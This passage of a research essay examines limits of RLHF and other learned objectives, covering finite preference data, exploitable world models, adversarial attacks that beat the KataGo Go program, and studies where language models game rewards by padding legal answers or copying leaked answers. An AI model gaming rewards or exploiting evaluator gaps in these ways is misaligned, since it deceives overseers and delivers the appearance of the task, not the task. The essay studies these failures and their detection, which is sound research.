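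The description of the labels does not match the proof. As described, raters favour the better action with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$ in one world and $1/2 - \varepsilon$ in the other. But if there are two actions and the better one differs between the worlds, raters favour a given action with the same probability in both. No number of labels could then distinguish the worlds, and the loss would never shrink. The proof instead uses labels that are noisy but right on average, so their distribution differs between the worlds.

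In either case, the bound concerns label quality, not outputs missing from the data. It also concerns rare prompts, which the policy cannot make more common, whereas optimization made the rare outputs in $S$ common enough to find. If raters are biased, on-policy labelling can make things worse. For example, if raters preferred the outputs in $S$ 62% of the time because those outputs stated falsehoods confidently, each new round would give the reward model more evidence that they are good.

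### When one error is too many

Even with unbiased labels, collecting new comparisons and retraining takes time to correct an error. Paul Christiano's essay *Low Stakes Alignment* calls a setting low-stakes if no single decision or small group of decisions matters much. The delay is acceptable in such a setting because developers can notice errors, collect labels and retrain before much harm is done. Christiano proposes working on this case because it separates finding a good objective from making a system pursue it robustly. A bound on cumulative regret is the right kind of guarantee here, because only average performance matters.

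In a high-stakes setting, a single error may be unacceptable. In the insulin task, for example, reward repair first trains a policy on a reward that puts too much weight on the cost of treatment, then lets this policy treat patients so that raters can compare the results. This does no harm in a simulator, but a real patient could die in the first round.

Chatbot developers can catch some errors before users see them by having raters read a sample of the policy's outputs. This works for errors that are common enough to appear in the sample and that raters can recognize. Sekhari and colleagues report that OpenAI used about 30,000 pieces of human feedback to train its early model InstructGPT. If raters checked that many outputs of the final policy and found nothing harmful, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 10,000 outputs is harmful. But a policy that writes a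 billion outputs could still produce nearly 100,000 harmful ones. The limit also holds only if users' prompts are like those in the test.

Some harms also build up from steps that look harmless. The informal notes *low vs high stakes alignment* describe an imagined catastrophe that requires 100 preconditions, none of them harmful in itself. Raters who judged each step separately would have no reason to object until the last one. The notes suggest counting each precondition as a harm, which might turn the problem back into a low-stakes one. Raters could do this only if they knew in advance which steps to look for.

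## Whether other learned objectives have the same limit

A developer who distrusts reward models could instead train on demonstrations, another model's ratings or automatic tests. Demonstrations and tests are also finite, as is the data used to train the rating model. These alternatives differ in how strongly training favors outputs that exploit errors in the objective, and in how easily a developer can find and correct those errors.

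| Objective | What is finite | Does an optimizer work against it? | Cost of a new label | Can a developer check the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF reward model | Human comparisons | Yes | One person's judgment | Only by asking people, who can be wrong |
| DPO's implicit reward | Human comparisons | Partly, since fitting the comparisons also changes the policy | One person's judgment | Only by asking people |
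| Reward inferred from demonstrations | Examples of expert behaviour | Yes | An expert's time to do the task | Only by asking the expert |
| AI-written feedback | The rating model's own training data | Yes | Computing time | Only by comparing with human judgments |
| Value function in offline reinforcement learning | Records of past decisions and results | Yes | A real trial, which may be dangerous | Yes, by running the policy |
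| World model | Records of what followed each action | Yes, if the agent plans with it | One more observed step | Yes, by acting and watching |
| Tests and verifiers | The cases and properties they check | Yes | Little to run a test, skilled work to write one | Often, with further tests or inspection |

DPO uses the same comparisons as RLHF and leaves just as much undetermined. Its loss depends only on the probabilities of the compared outputs. Suppose the policy gives both outputs in a pair a probability of 1% before training, and afterwards gives the preferred one 0.5% and the rejected one 0.05%. The preferred output is now ten times as probable as the rejected one, so the loss has fallen. But 1.45% of the probability has moved to other outputs, possibly ones no rater has seen. This may be part of why DPO overoptimizes too.

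Inverse reinforcement learning uses an expert's demonstrations to infer a reward under which the expert's behaviour is close to optimal. Experts mostly behave well, so their demonstrations contain few of the mistakes that the reward has to penalize. For example, a driver who never leaves the road provides little evidence about whether a ditch is worse than a kerb. Preference comparisons at least include rejected outputs. A developer could also train the policy to imitate the expert directly, without a reward. The policy would then not be optimized for high scores, but it would still have to guess what the expert would do in unfamiliar situations.

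With AI-written feedback, a language model compares the outputs in place of human raters. A developer could then afford the billion or so comparisons needed under the trend Aouad and colleagues found, and could label the policy's new outputs after every update. This would remove most of the error from having few comparisons. The rating model's disagreements with people would remain, and they may be largest on unusual outputs, where the rating model is extrapolating too. The experiments with gold-standard models can't measure this error because they treat the gold model's ratings as the truth.

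Offline reinforcement learning learns from records of past decisions, for example in medicine or education, where trying out new decisions could hurt people. A value function estimates the total future reward of taking an action in a given state and then following some policy. One common method starts from an arbitrary estimate and, in each round, fits a new function to the recorded reward plus the previous estimate of what comes next. Errors in one round therefore carry into the next round's training targets. Reward models avoid this problem because their targets come from raters. Jiang and Xie point out that realizability is often not enough for offline reinforcement learning. The usual remedy is to assume that the function class also contains the target of every round, a much stronger condition.

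Testing a learned policy is also harder than testing a classifier. In ordinary classification, 10,000 held-out examples are enough to estimate a model's error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Records of past decisions show how a new policy would perform only to the extent that the old decisions match the ones it would make. If the old policy chose at random between two actions for 20 steps, only about one run in a million followed any particular sequence of choices. This is the curse of horizon again. Estimating values for each state can often avoid it, but a learner that then picks the action with the highest estimated value is still subject to the optimizer's curse.

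### World models

A world model predicts what will happen after each action, so an agent can plan or practise inside it instead of in the real world. Even if the reward is exactly right, the agent may learn behaviour that works only because the predictions are wrong.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitability for transition models in the same way as hackability for rewards. A transition model gives the probability of each next state after an action. The true transition model and a learned one are exploitable on a set of policies if they rank two of those policies in opposite orders.

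The hackability proof does not carry over directly to transition models. It assumes that how often a policy visits each state does not depend on the reward used to judge it, but the same policy visits states at different rates under two different transition models.

The new proof again compares the directions in which the true and predicted values increase fastest. If these directions differ for some policy in an open set, the models are exploitable. If they agree throughout the open set, they agree for all policies, because the value of a policy is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, and agreement between such functions on an open set extends to all policies. The two models then put all policies in the same order. So if a set of policies contains an open set, a learned model is exploitable on it unless it ranks every policy as the true model does or one of the two models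 gives all policies the same value. This result applies to the set of all policies within some margin of the best and to the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

As with rewards, an inversion may be tiny, and training may never reach it. So the theorem shows that almost no learned world model is perfectly safe to optimize against, but not that planning with one usually does harm.

When the set of policies is finite, an imperfect but unhackable reward almost always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample to the corresponding guarantee for world models, with two states, two actions and three policies. The first policy earns 1 point per step in either state, the second earns nothing, and the third earns 1 point per step in one state only. Under every possible transition model, the first policy scores highest and the second lowest, so no two models ever order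 the policies differently, even harmlessly.

The counterexample shows that the guarantee for rewards doesn't extend to world models. But it doesn't support the paper's broader statement that exploitation "persists even in finite policy sets", because nothing in the example is exploitable. The paper acknowledges that the general question for finite sets is still open. A developer choosing among a few saved policies also has a simpler way to be safe, because a world model ranks them all correctly if their true values differ by at least 2 points and it estimates each value to within less than 1 point.

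The paper's positive result concerns how far ahead an agent can safely plan. It calls two models $\varepsilon$-exploitable if the learned one rates some policy more than $\varepsilon$ above another that is really better by more than $\varepsilon$. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let a reward $t$ steps ahead count $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one. The effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps that matter. Let $\delta$ be the model's largest error in the probability of any set of next states, over all states and actions. The models are not $\varepsilon$-exploitable as long as the effective horizon is at most

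$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing $\delta$ to 0.0001 extends it to 101.

Any longer horizon can be unsafe, as an example shows. An agent earns 1 point per step until it falls into a state where it permanently earns nothing. One action is safe, and the other causes a fall 1% of the time. If the learned model swaps the two actions, its predictions are off by only one percentage point, but an agent that relies on it always takes the risky action. With an effective horizon of 11, the agent earns 10 points instead of 11. With an effective horizon of 101, it earns 50.5 instead of 101.

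The bound uses the largest error over all states and actions, not the average error on the data. If a world model predicts everything in its training data accurately but is completely wrong about one untried action, $\delta$ is close to 1 and the safe horizon for $\varepsilon = 1$ is only about two steps. The guarantee therefore requires data covering every state and action, although an agent that stays in familiar states may be able to plan further ahead.

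A language model has no uncertainty about transitions, because the next state is always the text so far plus the chosen token. In RLHF, only the reward is uncertain. Errors in a world model are usually easier to detect than errors in a reward model, since an agent that acts on a wrong prediction can see the error.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

More data and automatic labels may not be enough to remove exploitable errors. The board game Go is a good test because the rules determine who has won and a program can generate as many games as its computing power allows. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself, using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one high-end graphics processor. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program searches through possible continuations before each move.

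In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary could query KataGo's network but could not see its weights. This setup resembles strong optimization against a fixed reward model with no penalty for reaching inputs unlike those the model was trained on.

The first adversary made KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. Training it took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped it completely. The researchers then trained another adversary against the protected program. This adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically predicted a win with over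 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

Amateurs can beat the adversary at Go. Its training used about 14% as much compute as KataGo's. A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's strategy from game records and won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot without computer assistance.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of self-play games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 test games against a KataGo network that used only a little search. But after further training, the adversary won again with a slightly different ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later networks and two other defences. In the table, search is the number of steps KataGo or its replacement takes per move. For the December 2023 network,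 64 steps are enough for superhuman play.

| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Win rate of the ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, after training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
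| New program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds are the closest parallel to on-policy labelling. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo partly on games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat the earlier adversaries but remained vulnerable to the last one, whose training used 26% as much compute. An adversary trained separately, with less than 5% as much compute, won 81% of games at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096. The rings differed in size and in the stones inside them. People find all variants about equally easy to handle, but what KataGo learned from one did not carry over well to the next.

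The new program used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, which suggests that the weakness is not limited to one network design. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays its equal may rarely explore such positions. If so, the problem is which positions the games cover rather than how many games are played. Another attack, which did not use a ring, got the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no benefit and won 91% of games at 512 search steps.

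It may still be possible to remove these errors. Defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and in the nine-round experiment the attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defences. Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might work. More search also helps. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the ring attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 search steps.

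KataGo still beats ordinary opponents easily because they do not search for its errors, whereas RLHF training does search for errors in the reward model. The Go adversaries searched much more freely than a policy under a KL penalty can, so their win rates are weak evidence of how often an RLHF policy will find serious errors.

### Objectives that are wrong as written

An objective can also fail when it is not learned and does not have to extrapolate. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on legal questions, using a formula that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. The formula scored every text as its designers had specified, but it did not measure correctness.

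The model had to end each response with "yes" or "no". On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because properly formatted answers fell from 90% to 11% of responses. Responses grew from 107 to 193 words on average. The formula kept rewarding length up to about 308 words, more than the response limit allowed, so many responses probably ended before the answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or ran out of space.

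How much worse the model became depends on the value of a missing answer. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0, the average score fell only from about 0.10 to 0.03. The drop is small because the model was barely better than chance before training. A user who needs an answer would still find the trained model nearly useless.

Sahoo and Shenk also prove that never answering is an optimal strategy under the formula. Their proof assumes that a response can have the same citations, jargon and length with or without an answer. Under that assumption, a long response that does answer scores just as well. The formula neither rewards nor penalizes answers themselves, but the length limit meant that an answer took up space that could have gone to citations and jargon.

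More data of the same kind would not help here. The developer has to change the formula, for instance by adding a reward for correct answers, which is easy in this task because the correct answers are known. In RLHF, by contrast, more comparisons can correct an extrapolation error without any change to the method.

Automatic tests and verifiers more directly reward what developers want, but they can have gaps too. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes verifiers that accept incomplete solutions, prompts that leak the answer, and multiple-choice questions that reward lucky guesses. In one experiment, each mathematics problem came with its correct answer disguised as an identification number. Training accuracy rose sharply, while test accuracy stagnated or fluctuated. After about 20 training steps, more than 90% of the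 responses studied relied on the leaked answer.

The answers that the verifier rewarded in this experiment were correct, but it was wrong to assume that a model could reach them only by solving the problem. Wang, Pham and colleagues could check this by replacing the hidden answer with a wrong one, since a model that then failed had been copying.

Developers usually do not know where the leak is, so the researchers also looked for signs of it inside the model. They computed how training on each response would change the model's parameters, used these changes to sort the responses into two groups, and inspected 16 examples from each group. On logic and programming tasks, this method detected reward hacking with an F1 score of about 80%, compared with about 60% for the best alternative. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found. Using the method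 to select training examples also reduced hacking and improved performance on the real task. Inspecting a few dozen responses can therefore be more useful than collecting thousands of additional test results.

### The finite-evaluation argument

The legal formula left out correctness. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that every evaluation leaves something out, and that reward hacking is therefore "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". They claim this holds for RLHF, DPO, AI-written feedback and any other method.

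In their model, the quality of an output has $N$ dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity, and the evaluation covers only $K$ of them. The AI system divides a limited amount of effort among the dimensions, with diminishing returns in each. The true objective gives dimension $i$ the weight $w_i$, and the evaluation gives each dimension it covers a reward weight $r_i$. The system behaves as if the weights were

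$$\tilde w_i = \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i \ \text{ if the evaluation covers } i, \qquad \tilde w_i = (1-\lambda)\,w_i \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation, rather than the true objective, determines the system's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that the system never puts more effort into an omitted dimension than is ideal, and that its total true quality is below the ideal.

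The shortfall can be small. Suppose there are two equally important dimensions, the evaluation covers only the first, and quality in each is the square root of effort. With $w_1 = w_2 = r_1 = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the system puts 80% of its effort into the first dimension. Its total quality is 1.34, which is 5% less than the 1.41 it would get from an even split.

Training can also fall short of the ideal without doing harm. If the system had used only half of its effort before training, split evenly, its total quality would have been 1.00, and training would have improved it by a third. Training would have made the system worse if it had already been splitting its full effort evenly. The model includes no starting policy, so the theorem applies equally to both cases.

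The result depends on the assumption that omitted dimensions get no reward weight, which does not follow from the evaluation being finite. Wang and Huang argue that a single overall score covers only one dimension, however complex the reward model behind it. But the true objective in their model is itself a single number, a weighted sum of all $N$ qualities. A single score that gave each quality the right weight would equal that sum and lead the system to the ideal allocation.

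Human raters compare whole answers, so any quality they notice can influence the reward model. Having few comparisons makes the model's weights on these qualities imprecise, but it doesn't set them to zero. The assumption of zero weight fits qualities that raters cannot detect, such as an error in a field they do not know. More comparisons by the same raters would not help with those, so the limit comes from human judgment rather than the amount of data.

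Wang and Huang also propose using the ratio $\tilde w_i / w_i$ to predict hacking before a system is in use. They claim that if all dimensions have the same returns to effort, any dimension the evaluation covers gets too much effort whenever its ratio is above 1. This is not true in general, because effort depends on how the ratios compare with each other. With three equally important dimensions, square-root returns, and ratios of 1.5, 2.5 and 0.5, the first dimension gets 26% of the effort instead of the ideal 33%.

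Wang and Huang also claim that hacking gets worse "without bound" as AI systems gain more tools. If every pair of tools can interact, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions of quality and 100 tools create at least 5,050, so an evaluation budget that grows more slowly than the number of dimensions covers an ever smaller share of them. This holds if each interaction must be evaluated separately. But Wang and Huang also assume that the shortfall grows as coverage shrinks, which their theorem does not establish. With the same weights and returns as in the two-dimensional example, the shortfall is 5% when the evaluation covers half of the dimensions and 0.5% when it covers 1% of them. The shortfall falls because, in their model, the system allocates effort among unevaluated dimensions according to the true objective, so an evaluation that covers very few dimensions causes very little distortion.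 The claim would hold if only the evaluation influenced the system ($\lambda = 1$), but their theorem excludes that case.

### What is particular to RLHF

Any of these objectives can fail when optimization reaches cases where the data or tests do not determine the right answer. Correcting such errors in RLHF takes an unusual amount of human work, because each comparison takes a person's time and provides at most one bit of often noisy information. By contrast, when KataGo's developer adds a new kind of position to self-play, the program learns the result of every game without human help.

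The truth is also harder to establish from preference comparisons. A lost game or a failed prediction is evidence that does not depend on anyone's opinion, but a rater may prefer a false answer because it sounds convincing. AI-written feedback makes labels cheap but does not solve this problem. Tests solve it for some tasks, such as writing programs to a clear specification, but not for most of what people ask a chatbot to do.

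RLHF has an advantage in other ways because its policy starts as a capable language model. Modest optimization can already be useful, and a developer can stop when human raters no longer see an improvement. Stopping early is not an option for an agent that must plan a hundred steps ahead with an uncertain world model if shorter plans are useless. KataGo's developer also cannot limit how far an opponent searches for weaknesses in the program.

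## Whether the limit counts as fundamental or tractable

Casper and colleagues sort 23 problems with RLHF into 10 fundamental and 13 tractable ones. They call a problem fundamental if overcoming it "would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF", and tractable if better methods within RLHF could reasonably deal with it. They class reward-model misgeneralization as fundamental, but the reasons they give apply to almost any learned objective.

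The test depends on what counts as RLHF. Casper and colleagues define it as any method that combines collecting human feedback, fitting a reward model and optimizing a policy. Developers may repeat these steps and add penalties when fitting the reward model or training the policy. A developer who collects new comparisons, combines several reward models or replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty is therefore still using RLHF. DPO arguably falls outside the definition because it trains the policy without a separate reward model.

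One sentence about the test seems to be missing a "not", both in the main text and in an appendix. In it, the survey concedes that better methods can alleviate many fundamental problems, then adds that "they could be fully addressed with RLHF". The survey then concludes that developers should avoid these problems by not using RLHF, or compensate for them with other safety measures. That would not follow if RLHF could fully solve them, and the survey's discussion section says it cannot.

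### The labels and their reasons

The appendix gives a short reason for each label. The table shows the problems closest to the limits of finite preference data, and two others for comparison. The survey labels borderline cases "marginal."

| Problem | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models misgeneralize from correctly labelled data | Fundamental, marginal | Better sampling helps, but a finite sample cannot perfectly represent infinite support, and conditions in use always differ from training |
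| Policies do badly in use even if all rewards in training were correct | Fundamental, marginal | Same as above |
| Optimizing an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking | Fundamental | Hacking always remains possible |
| Training the reward model and policy together shifts the data | Tractable | Updating both at the same time, or other strategies, can mitigate it |
| The policy overfits to a reward model that is inaccurate on new outputs | Tractable | Better training methods can address it |
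| Raters make simple mistakes | Tractable, marginal | Mistakes will always occur, but better working conditions and quality checks can address them |
| Adversaries can exploit policies | Tractable, marginal | Certified robustness has proved intractable in practice, but robust optimization can address the problem |

Developers can reduce both rater mistakes and reward misgeneralization but cannot eliminate either, yet Casper and colleagues label only misgeneralization "fundamental". They acknowledge that the distinction between fundamental and tractable problems is "soft", and they mark five of the 23 problems as marginal.

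The overfitting problem, which is largely reward misgeneralization under another name, is a harder case. Casper and colleagues write that a reward model will typically be inaccurate away from its data, "precisely where the policy will learn to go". They add that developers usually solve this by collecting new preference labels after some policy training. Collecting them too often wastes information in the labels, and collecting them too seldom lets the policy reach outputs that the reward model scores unreliably. The policy's shift toward such outputs makes misgeneralization harmful in RLHF, and here they call that shift tractable.

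Both terms could apply, but to different parts of the problem. Choosing when to collect new preference labels could be tractable, while the error that remains under even the best schedule could be fundamental. An error that is fundamental in this sense could be large or small.

The arguments for calling misgeneralization fundamental also vary in strength. The argument from infinite support fails when the reward has a simple enough structure, as in the example with ten weights. The survey's main text gives a different argument, that many reward functions can fit even unlimited data. If so, the finite sample would not be the main obstacle. But once comparisons connect all the outputs for a prompt, the remaining ambiguity is a constant that does not affect which policy is best.

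The observation that conditions in use always differ from training is more convincing, since it doesn't depend on how many outputs are possible. But such a difference causes errors only if the reward model or the policy extrapolates wrongly. Some differences are also easier to deal with than others. RLHF changes which outputs the reward model has to score, and a developer can measure this change before release by sampling the policy. Changes in users' prompts are harder to deal with because a developer can't sample future prompts before release.

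### Leaving RLHF

The table gives the same reason for policy misgeneralization as for reward misgeneralization, so the reason has little to do with reward models. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example from the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin the agent had to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent avoided the obstacles competently but ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward had been correct throughout training, so a perfect reward model would not have helped.

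World models, demonstrations and automatic tests can also leave the right answer undetermined. A developer who switched from RLHF to DPO would arguably have left RLHF, but would still depend on the same preference comparisons.

Having people score the policy's outputs directly during training would remove the reward model's errors, and Casper and colleagues suggest this might be necessary in certain safety-critical situations. A run like those of Wang, Du and colleagues would need 307,200 scores, which at a minute each would take one person about two and a half years of working time. That is feasible for a small experiment, but the trained policy, rather than the reward model, would then have to extrapolate to prompts on which nobody had scored its outputs.

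The survey's test is whether a developer has to leave RLHF, but its reason applies to learning from any finite sample, with or without RLHF. Read literally, the test still classes a problem that no method can overcome as fundamental, because RLHF cannot overcome it either. Casper and colleagues accept one such case. They call it fundamental that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society, while describing this as "a broader limitation of AI alignment itself". Developers cannot avoid problems of this kind by not using RLHF, so only the advice to compensate for them still applies.

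Some of the labels are even the opposite of what the test implies. Casper and colleagues describe the two problems of training a reward model and a policy jointly as "rather unique to RLHF". A developer could avoid both by using another method, but the survey classes them as tractable.

### Later accounts of the classification

Later authors have used the 2023 labels in different senses. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original test, under which fundamental problems require an alternative to RLHF. The authors emphasize that the labels cover only the technical side of training, not how people interact with the finished system.

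Pierucci and colleagues extend the fundamental limitations to all preference-based methods, including Constitutional AI, in which a language model judges outputs according to written principles. They say developers must either accept bounds on what these methods can achieve or develop alternatives. This avoids the empty advice, because a developer can accept a bound even if no alternative exists. However, the particular limitations they discuss are misleading outputs and the difficulty of expressing human values as a reward, not finite samples. They propose governing AI agents at runtime through monitoring and penalties, which compensates for errors in training without removing them.

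The survey labels four of its five reward-model problems fundamental and six of its ten feedback problems tractable. A third account, *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026), departs furthest from the survey, reporting that it separates tractable problems with reward modelling from irreducible limits of human evaluators. That division still has some merit as a proposal, because new comparisons by the same raters can correct an extrapolation error that they recognize, but not an error that none of them can see.

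### Four tests

People who disagree about whether the limit is fundamental or tractable may be applying different tests. The table applies four of these tests to errors caused by having a finite set of comparisons.

| Test | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Must a developer leave RLHF to overcome the error? | Yes, but for most tasks no known alternative overcomes it either | Fundamental, but not specific to RLHF |
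| Can a developer remove the error entirely? | Not in general | Fundamental |
| Can a developer make the error small at a feasible cost? | Often, if the comparisons cover what the policy produces and raters can judge it | Mostly tractable |
| Can a developer make the error small enough for the stakes? | Often if single errors do little harm, but seldom with confidence if one error could be disastrous | Depends on the use |

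The survey's own test counts the limit as fundamental even in one of the easiest cases for developers. For mathematics problems with known answers, a developer can replace the reward model with a program that checks each answer, which removes most of the error. This solution lies outside RLHF, so the limit clearly passes the test for being fundamental. The limit is much more troublesome in open-ended conversation, where no such program exists.

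It is too strict to call the limit tractable only if the error can be removed completely. A poll of 1,000 people can easily miss the true share of support by three percentage points, and no larger sample would make it exact, but polls are still useful. Rater mistakes would also count as fundamental under this test, along with most of the other problems that the survey calls tractable.

A developer doesn't need an exact reward model to choose good outputs either. If every score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward, the highest-scoring output has a true reward at most $2\varepsilon$ below the best. If the best output's true reward exceeds all others by more than $2\varepsilon$, it also gets the highest score. Both guarantees depend on the largest error over all candidate outputs, which can be far larger than the average error, as in the rare-set example.

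A more informative test is whether a feasible number of comparisons can make the error small. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that the trained policy's shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that the reward is linear and that the data cover its features well. If 10,000 comparisons left a shortfall of 0.1, a million would reduce it to 0.01 and 100 million to 0.001. At a minute per comparison, a million would take one person about eight working years, which a large developer could afford, and 100 million would take more than 800.

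The developer's choices matter most for the coverage assumption. Comparisons of the reference policy's outputs may not cover what the optimized policy writes, but the developer can collect new comparisons of the optimized policy's outputs that do. In the rare-set example, sampling the optimized policy cut the number of comparisons needed to correct the error by a factor of 250. The limit is tractable for errors like this one, which optimization exposes and raters can recognize.

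The limit no longer counts as tractable if raters cannot recognize the error, because more labels from them would not help. The same is true if the developer wants much stronger optimization without labeling new outputs as the policy changes. Based on the trend that Aouad and colleagues measured, large further gains would then take more comparisons than human raters could supply.

### Small enough for the stakes

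Whether a reward model's error is small enough depends on how the system is used. If one output in 10,000 contains a mistake caused by the reward model, a system that produces a million outputs a day makes about 100 such mistakes a day. The same error rate may be acceptable in a system that recommends restaurants, but not in one that manages a hospital's records if each mistake deletes a patient's file.

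A developer can therefore also make progress by lowering the stakes, for example by requiring a person to approve every deletion. More generally, Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues draw on system safety, the study of accidents in complex systems, to argue that design choices about the model or algorithm cannot by themselves make an AI system safe. They say developers also have to consider where people use the system, whom it affects and which institutions surround it. On this view, classifying the limits of RLHF as fundamental or tractable could not settle whether a particular system is safe enough.

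Theoretical guarantees are weakest where the stakes are high. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* warns that people could underestimate errors if they apply its results to safety-critical domains, because real preferences may not be linear. Average performance is also a limited guide, since Casper and colleagues note that RLHF seems to improve a system's average behaviour but has an unclear effect on its worst behaviour.

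Nayebi's advice to concentrate on the most safety-critical cases can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose one request in 100,000 concerns a dangerous subject. If a developer tests the system on 3,000 such requests and finds no failures, the failure rate on that subject is below about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Failures on that subject then affect fewer than about one in 100 million requests overall. Establishing the same limit with randomly chosen requests would take about 300 million tests.

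Targeted testing works only if the test requests resemble those real users make and the developer knows which subjects are dangerous. It therefore makes the problem more tractable for known hazards but does little about hazards nobody has thought of.

Other safeguards can catch some of the remaining failures. Casper and colleagues recommend combining several that fail in different circumstances. They caution that safeguards with unrelated failures may be hard to find, because many of RLHF's problems are not unique to it. If two safeguards each miss one harmful output in 100 and their failures are independent, together they miss one in 10,000. If the second always fails when the first does, adding it catches no additional failures. An output filter trained on the same comparisons as the reward model would probably share some of its errors. A rule that blocks deletions without approval would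 not share them, although the person giving approval could still make a mistake.

### What follows from each label

The main reason to call the limit fundamental is that more data alone may not overcome it. A developer who treated it as only a shortage of data might keep buying comparisons of the reference policy's outputs while optimization moved the policy away from those outputs. Wang and Huang compare the result to "whack-a-mole" because each time developers fix one kind of reward hacking, another tends to appear in a quality nobody was monitoring. Their theorem does not show that this must continue, but developers would be unwise to assume it will stop.

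Casper and colleagues point out that RLHF optimizes for human approval, so many of its failures will be hard for people to notice. A developer who expects some error to remain has reason to add independent safeguards and limit what the system may do. Outsiders also need evidence of how large the error is. Their survey recommends that companies using RLHF in high-stakes applications report how they evaluated the reward model, including the results of deliberate attempts to make it fail.

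Those who call the limit tractable can point out that developers know how to reduce the error. Casper and colleagues themselves write that better sampling "can and should" address misgeneralization. A developer who took "fundamental" to mean hopeless might neglect data coverage, or switch to another learned objective and wrongly believe the problem was gone.

*From Approximation to Emergence* describes Goodhart's law as a useful warning but "not a theorem about every reward model", and preference optimization as safer when the comparisons cover the outputs likely after training. It recommends that developers monitor training in several ways, including by tracking KL divergence and accuracy on held-out comparisons and by reading examples with extreme rewards. These examples are especially useful because optimization favours the highest-scoring outputs, whether they are good or overrated. Reading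 them takes little effort and helps developers decide what raters should compare next.

Both sides can agree that some error will remain and that new labels can reduce it. They are more likely to disagree about how quickly the worst errors shrink as developers find and correct them. The evidence is mixed. The rewards that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repaired withstood longer optimization in two tasks but not in a third, and KataGo remained vulnerable after nine rounds of attack and defence. Neither experiment tested this with human raters and a language model.
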